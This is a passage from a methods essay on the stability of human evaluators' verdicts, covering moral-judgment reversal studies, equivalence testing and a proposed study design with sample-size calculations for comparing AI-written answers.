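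Researchers should recheck the key not only when stable verdicts contradict it, but also on a random sample of the items where evaluators agree with it. Rechecking only the contradictions would correct many independent faults, but would never find a mistake that the evaluators share. Similarly, reviewing only failed tasks would miss tests that accept incomplete solutions, which OpenAI's engineers considered the main problem in 9.4% of SWE-Bench Pro. Ideally, people who did not write the key would recheck the sample with more time and different tools, and the researchers would publish the share of answers that changed.

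These corrections don't refute the known-answer view, because a key that is wrong on 5% of items can still reveal that 40% of stable verdicts are wrong. Such a key can't distinguish an error rate of 1% from one of 3%, however.

### Value questions and repeated moral judgments

Some questions without an answer key may have no correct answer. The advice about the family dispute might misdescribe inheritance law, and researchers can estimate how often evaluators miss mistakes like that. But the advice might also tell a daughter to put her career before her father's care. If no fact settles whether that is good advice, a stable verdict on it can't be correct or incorrect, so error rates from known-answer items don't apply to it. Researchers can still test whether evaluators give the same verdict twice.

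Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022), in *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, had 288 people judge six dilemmas about whether someone should cause one person's death to save five others, then judge them again six to eight days later. The researchers changed the characters' names to make the repetition less obvious. On a seven-point scale from "definitely should" to "definitely should not", 49% of ratings changed and 14% crossed the midpoint (8% to 20%, depending on the dilemma). Such dilemmas may not be unusual, since Rehren, in *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, found that judgments about them were about as stable as agreement with general moral statements.

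Most of these reversals do not seem to come from careful reconsideration. When 241 of the participants judged the dilemmas a third time, the odds of a reversal were nearly five times as high where the same person had already reversed once. People who change their minds for good reasons should usually keep the new verdict. About 16% of participants said that thinking or talking about the dilemmas had changed their mind on at least one, but these participants made only 19% of the reversals between the first two rounds. People who scored higher on a test of open-minded thinking were no more likely to reverse. Self-reports are weak evidence of people's reasons, but all three results support the same conclusion.

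*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two experiments in which participants chose which of two fictional patients should receive a kidney. The larger experiment's analysis covered 52 people, who saw six pairs of patients twice in each of up to ten sessions. People departed from their own usual choice at most 1% of the time on three pairs where nearly everyone agreed, and 12 to 14% of the time on three controversial pairs. Reversals between two sittings would be more common than these departures, because someone who makes the same choice 87% of the time will give different answers in about 23% of pairs of independent judgments (2 × 0.87 × 0.13).

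Haste and wrong clicks explain little of this inconsistency. People took longer when they departed from their usual choice, and they had to confirm every choice before it counted. They were less consistent when the two patients seemed about equally deserving by their own standards, which were estimated from all their choices. Random variation would have this effect, since a small change in how someone weighs age against waiting time can change a close decision.

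### Noise or a change of values

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues ran a similar study with 404 people over three to five sessions (*Moral Change or Noise?*, 2025, for the 2026 conference of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence). On average, people departed from their usual choice 6 to 20% of the time, and more often when a pair involved more trade-offs. The researchers also fitted a statistical model to each person's choices in each session to estimate how much weight the person gave features such as years of life gained, past crimes and number of children.

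Some participants relied on fewer features as the sessions went on. Among those who gave inconsistent answers, 55 had fairly steady estimated weights, so their inconsistency looks like noise. The estimated weights of another 153 shifted, which looks more like a change of values.

However, noisy answers can make the estimated weights shift even if a person's values stay the same. Boerstler and colleagues estimated the size of this problem by simulating participants who followed one fixed rule without error. Models fitted to different sessions of the simulated choices agreed on 88.6% of possible pairs, compared with 79.6% for real people in the larger experiment. More than half of the disagreement between a real person's sessions could therefore come from fitting a model to so few choices.

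Predictions over time give better evidence of systematic change. If answers are only noisy, a model trained on someone's early choices should predict their choices equally well a day later and a week later. Keswani and colleagues tested this in the group of 153 with models trained on four different sessions. For three of those sessions, predictions became clearly worse with time. Some of these people's values may have changed, but their answers may also have become noisier as they lost interest. The researchers conclude that choices alone can't show why a person changed. People may have moved toward fewer features because they were tired or because they had worked out what mattered to them.

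None of these studies added time, tools or arguments from one session to the next, so they don't show whether more deliberation would settle moral verdicts. They do show how much those verdicts vary at roughly constant effort, which a study of added effort would need as its baseline.

A defender of the scrutiny view can reply that stability matters even more for value questions than for factual ones. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong argue that two incompatible judgments of the same act in the same circumstances can't both be correct, and that we can't tell which to trust without an independent way to choose between them. Rawls excluded unstable judgments for much the same reason. Noisy judgments can still be useful, because repetition can reduce the noise. If someone favors one patient 80% of the time, the majority of five independent judgments will favor that patient about 94% of the time. Scrutiny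 is also supposed to produce reversals when they follow from good arguments.

On the construction view, repetition may only reveal the answer that one procedure tends to produce. Repeatedly choosing between two lists of features could lead people to adopt a simple rule, such as always favoring the patient who would gain more years of life. Their choices would become stable, but they might never have adopted the rule if they had met the patients or written a hospital policy. Wording also affects people's answers. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, tested four ways of framing moral questions on the same people and found further evidence that some of their moral judgments are unreliable. Repeating one procedure more times can't show whether another procedure would have led to the opposite choice, as happened with the casino bets.

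## A study design that could separate the three views

Recchia and colleagues' main experiment comes closest to a study that could separate the three views, because its participants gave three probabilities per question as they put in more effort. But it had no control in which effort stayed the same, and it used only questions with known answers. Separating the views would take more kinds of item and more groups.

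### Items and groups

In the design below, every item is a pair of AI-written answers to the same question, and the verdict is which one is better. On Chatbot Arena, verdicts of this form drifted less over time than verdicts about whether answers were good enough. The study has 100 items of each of three kinds:

- **Known-answer items.** For example, one of two medical answers misstates a dose, and the researchers have the manufacturer's leaflet.
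- **Delayed-answer items.** Two answers give different figures for a company's debts, and an auditor will find out which is right three months after the evaluators finish. Until then the researchers don't know either, so they can't pick items that mislead people or let the answer slip. Forecasts are less suitable, because a careful forecast can fail through bad luck.
- **Value questions.** Two pieces of advice tell a daughter to put her career or her father's care first.

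The effort schedule has four levels, which limit evaluators to a total of 1, 4, 16 and 64 minutes per item. Evaluators can search archived web pages starting at the second level, read arguments for both answers starting at the third, and read new arguments at the fourth. This mixes several kinds of effort, which is acceptable because the study is designed to test whether verdicts settle, not what settles them. Evaluators work alone and never see one another's verdicts, so they can't conform to them.

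| Group | What its members do |
|---|---|
| Full schedule | Judge at all four levels |
| Same-effort control | Follow the schedule to 4 or 16 minutes, then judge again with no added time or material |
| High effort only | Give a single verdict after 64 minutes |
| Fresh evaluators | Judge from the full-schedule group's sources and notes, without its verdicts; a random half then work for another 48 minutes, and everyone judges again |

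Just before each of the last two steps, researchers randomly choose the same-effort control group from people already in the schedule, so that both groups have the same history.

In every group, a random half of the evaluators choose the better answer. The other half score both answers from 0 to 100, and the higher score counts as their verdict. Each comparison in the study answers a different question:

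| Comparison | Question it answers |
|---|---|
| Reversals in the full schedule and in the same-effort control | Does more effort change verdicts beyond noise? |
| Final verdicts in the full schedule and with high effort only | Did earlier verdicts hold later ones in place? |
| Reversals among fresh evaluators who did and didn't keep working | Had the original evaluators stopped too soon? |
| Survival of right and wrong verdicts on known-answer items | Is a surviving verdict more likely to be right? |
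| Error rates on known-answer and delayed-answer items | Does a measured error rate carry over to new items? |
| Choosing and scoring on value questions | Does the settled verdict depend on how researchers ask? |

### A rule for calling verdicts settled

Researchers should register a stabilization rule before they collect any data. Under the rule proposed here, verdicts on one kind of item count as settled only if they meet all four conditions:

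1. Excess reversal is below 5 percentage points at both of the last two steps, according to an equivalence test, and the control group reverses no more than 10% of its verdicts.
2. At least 80% of evaluators use most of the added time at each of those steps.
3. When evaluators finally see decisive evidence against their verdict, they reverse at least 80% as often as people who are new to the item.
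4. The full-schedule and high-effort-only groups divide between the two answers in nearly the same way, with an average difference below 10 points, again according to an equivalence test.

The thresholds are examples, and other studies might need different ones. The control group's reversals need a limit because people who guess at both levels show no excess reversal. Even a 10% reversal rate could mean that a fifth of the verdicts are pure guesses.

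To check whether evaluators use the extra time, researchers can ask them to record their screens, as Recchia and colleagues did. That study allowed substitutes, and at least one participant handed the task to someone else. In a study of reversals, a substitute's verdict could look like a change of mind, so researchers would have to forbid substitutes and check for them. Evaluators who ignore the extra time stay in the analysis.

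For a value question, the decisive evidence can be any fact that changes most newcomers' verdicts, such as a letter in which the father asks to move into a care home.

### Why a non-significant difference is not enough

Suppose 8 of 100 verdicts reverse in the full schedule and 5 of 100 in the control group. The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that the verdicts have settled. The 95% interval runs from about −4 to 10 points, so the data are also compatible with a large effect of effort. A smaller study would be even less likely to find a significant difference, so if non-significance counted as settling, researchers could reach that conclusion more easily by collecting less data.

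Researchers in other fields often make this mistake. The Reproducibility Project: Cancer Biology counted a finding of no effect as successfully replicated if neither the original study nor the repeat was significant. By this criterion, 11 of 15 replications succeeded. *Replication of null results* (Pawel, Heyard and colleagues, 2024) applied an equivalence test with a generous margin, and only 4 of the 15 succeeded, while the rest were inconclusive. *The Need for Equivalence Testing in Economics* (Fitzgerald) reanalyzed 135 claims of no effect from leading economics journals. For the average claim, 36 to 63% of the supporting estimates failed lenient equivalence tests.

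In an *equivalence test*, researchers assume that the effect of effort is at least as large as a stated margin and look for evidence that it is smaller, whereas in an ordinary test they assume no effect and look for evidence of one. *Equivalence Tests* (Lakens, 2017) describes the usual version, which has an upper and a lower margin and counts an effect as equivalent to zero if its 90% confidence interval lies entirely between them. Testing against the upper margin alone suits the first condition, because only a positive excess means that added effort is causing more reversals than noise does. The fourth condition needs both margins.

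For example, suppose 6% of 1,040 verdicts reverse in the full schedule and 5% of 1,040 in the control group. After allowing for the correlations discussed below, the upper limit of the 90% interval for the difference is about 3.9 points, so the verdicts pass this step. If only 80% of evaluators used the extra time, the limit for those who did is 3.9/0.8, or about 4.9 points, still just below the 5-point margin. With far more data, an excess of 2 points could be significantly above zero and significantly below 5, and the verdicts would still pass because the rule allows a small effect.

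Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, separates methods for showing that no meaningful effect exists, such as equivalence tests, from methods for showing that no effect exists at all, such as Bayes factors. Methods that test for a meaningful effect fit better here, since an hour of research will almost always change somebody's mind.

Requiring two successive passes makes a false claim less likely. If the true excess is 5 points at both steps, each test will wrongly pass about 5% of the time, and both will pass about 0.25% of the time if their errors are independent. Pawel and colleagues make the same calculation for an original study and its replication. If only one step has a large excess, the chance of a false claim can still be close to 5%.

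Researchers have to choose the margin beforehand. *What to make of equivalence testing with a post-specified margin?* (2018) explains that a very small margin leaves the test with little power and a very large one makes the claim meaningless, while the bias from choosing a margin afterward is unclear. Where nothing else determines the margin, Lakens suggests the smallest effect that researchers have the resources to detect. That would be a poor choice here, because a smaller budget would widen the margin and make it easier to count verdicts as settled. It makes more sense to ask the people who will rely on the verdicts how many further reversals they could tolerate.

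### How many verdicts the study needs

Estimating a reversal rate of about 5% to within 3 points, with 95% confidence, takes

n = 1.96² × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.03² ≈ 203

independent verdicts. But verdicts by the same person are not independent, because some people waver more than others. Researchers who randomize whole groups, such as school classes, have the same problem and multiply the sample by a *design effect*:

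design effect = 1 + ρ(m − 1).

Here m is the number of observations in each group and ρ is the correlation between them. According to *Methods for sample size determination in cluster randomized trials*, this formula also works for yes-or-no outcomes, so it applies to reversals. In this study, each evaluator's verdicts form a group. With 20 verdicts per evaluator and a correlation of 0.1, the design effect is 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9, so researchers need about 590 verdicts from 30 people.

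The correlation of 0.1 is a guess. *Cluster-randomized Studies in Educational Research* puts most such correlations between 0 and 0.2, which would make the design effect anything from 1 to 4.8.

Verdicts on the same item are also correlated, since some items are harder to settle. Owen (2007), in *The pigeonhole bootstrap*, gives the variance of an average when both kinds of correlation are present. His formula implies a design effect of

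1 + 19ρₑ + (k − 1)ρᵢ,

where ρₑ is the correlation within evaluators, ρᵢ is the correlation within items and k is the number of verdicts per item. If both correlations are 0.1, the sample needed for the same precision depends heavily on the number of items:

| Items | Verdicts needed | Evaluators |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | No number is enough | – |
| 40 | 1,150 | 58 |
| 60 | 860 | 43 |
| 100 | 710 | 36 |

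With only 20 items, the margin of error stays slightly above 3 points even with unlimited evaluators, because the 20 items may not be typical. Differences between items may matter even more than this table assumes. In a model of confidence in the right answer, Recchia and colleagues found that items varied about three times as much as participants did (standard deviations of 0.85 and 0.29 on the log-odds scale). The ratio may differ for reversals, but researchers should plan for many items.

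*Implementing planned missingness in stimulus sampling designs* cites simulations in which detecting small effects could take more than 100 items, and warns that judging so many can tire participants. Giving each evaluator a random 20 of the 100 items avoids most of that burden.

Comparing two groups takes more verdicts than estimating one rate. Suppose 5% of verdicts reverse in both groups and researchers want a 90% chance of showing that the excess is below 5 points. Each group then needs

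(1.645 + 1.282)² × 2 × 0.05 × 0.95 / 0.05² ≈ 325

independent verdicts, or about 940 with the design effect of 2.9. Because both groups judge the same items, differences in how shaky the items are mostly cancel out. Differences in how much effort matters for each item do not. If the excess varies between items with a standard deviation of 5 points, each group needs about 1,030 verdicts, which 52 evaluators can supply. With a margin of 3 points, it would need about 3,440.

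With these figures, verdicts that have settled have a 90% chance of passing each step, and so roughly an 80% chance of passing both. The figures also depend on noise. If 15% of verdicts reverse with no added effort, the figure of 325 rises to about 870. That rate is realistic, since fingerprint examiners and people judging moral dilemmas both reversed about 14% of their verdicts without added effort. It would also exceed the rule's 10% limit. Noise may be lower after an hour of work, and a pilot could test this.

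The formulas are approximations. *Key considerations for designing, conducting and analysing a cluster randomized trial* advises care with small samples and rare outcomes, for which simulation may be a better guide. Reversals at the last step will probably be rare, so researchers should simulate the whole study before they decide its size.

### What each view predicts

| Result | Scrutiny view | Known-answer view | Construction view |
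|---|---|---|---|
| Known-answer items | Wrong verdicts reverse far more often than right ones in every subject | The difference varies by subject, so researchers have to measure it | No firm prediction, since these items have facts to get right |
| Delayed-answer items | Few settled verdicts are wrong | The error rate is close to the one on similar known-answer items | No firm prediction |
| Full schedule and high effort only | The groups reach the same verdicts | No firm prediction | The groups differ on value questions, because early verdicts shape later ones |
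| Choosing and scoring on value questions | The two forms move closer together as effort rises | No firm prediction, since there is no key | Each form settles, but on different verdicts |
| Result that would count against the view | Wrong verdicts survive as often as right ones | Error rates are low in every subject, or known-answer items fail to predict the delayed ones | Both forms and both groups settle on the same verdicts |

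The known-answer view could fail in two ways. If settled verdicts are seldom wrong in any subject, that supports the scrutiny view. If error rates on known-answer items do not predict those on delayed-answer items, checking verdicts against known answers is of little use, and people have no reason under either view to trust a settled verdict.

Researchers should register their predicted error rate for the delayed-answer items before the auditor reports. The test will reliably detect only fairly large differences. If about 12% of settled verdicts are wrong on both kinds of item and errors on the same item are correlated at 0.3, the two measured rates could easily differ by 7 percentage points by chance.

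For the value questions, researchers also have to register which answer they expect scoring to favor in each pair. Otherwise, shifts in opposite directions could cancel out in the average. Researchers had a clear prediction for the casino bets, but if they have none for advice, finding no average difference would be only weak evidence against the construction view. Even if choosing and scoring agree, a third way of asking could lead to another verdict.

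Each view could be right about different items. For example, scrutiny might remove most errors from medical answers, while verdicts on the daughter's dilemma might depend on whether people choose between answers or score them.

### Cost and smaller studies

For each kind of item, 156 people would start the schedule, of whom 52 would reach the last level and 104 would serve as controls along the way. Another 52 would judge only at high effort, and 52 would be fresh evaluators. Each kind would require about 3,300 hours of work, and all three would require roughly 10,000.

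Recchia and colleagues paid $17.50 for each question with about 20 minutes of research. At that rate, the evaluators would cost about $520,000, not counting payments to auditors or to the people who write the arguments. People in the full schedule would each work for about 21 hours. That is demanding, but people in the Recchia experiment each did about 16 hours of research, and 67 of the 70 planned for the first wave finished.

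Researchers can avoid an expensive failure by starting with a pilot. For comparisons of AI models, Lee recommends collecting 30 to 100 judgments, using them to estimate the sample size the full study needs, and checking whether the budget can cover it. If it can't, researchers should change the design or report that the study is too small. A pilot this size gives only a rough idea of the noise. If 3 of 50 verdicts reverse, the true reversal rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 17%.

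A small study can much more easily show that verdicts have not settled than that they have. If 25% of verdicts reverse with more effort and 5% without it, a study with nine evaluators and about 180 verdicts in each group has a 90% chance of detecting the difference. Someone who suspects that one-minute verdicts are unreliable could test this in a few days.

Evaluators can also serve as their own controls. Each one extends her work on a random half of her items from 16 to 64 minutes per item and judges the other half again with no added effort. Her general tendency to waver then affects both halves and largely cancels out, so about 320 verdicts in each condition are enough for the 5-point margin. With 32 evaluators and 20 items each, this would take about 430 hours and cost around $22,000. But evaluators who have just spent an hour on some items may look harder at the others, which would make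 the excess seem too small.

This smaller study tests only one step, so it can't satisfy the full rule. With known-answer items, it can still show whether right verdicts survive an hour of scrutiny more often than wrong ones, which is the main dispute between the scrutiny and known-answer views. Testing the construction view requires a different small study, in which people judge value questions only at high effort, and a random half choose while the others score.
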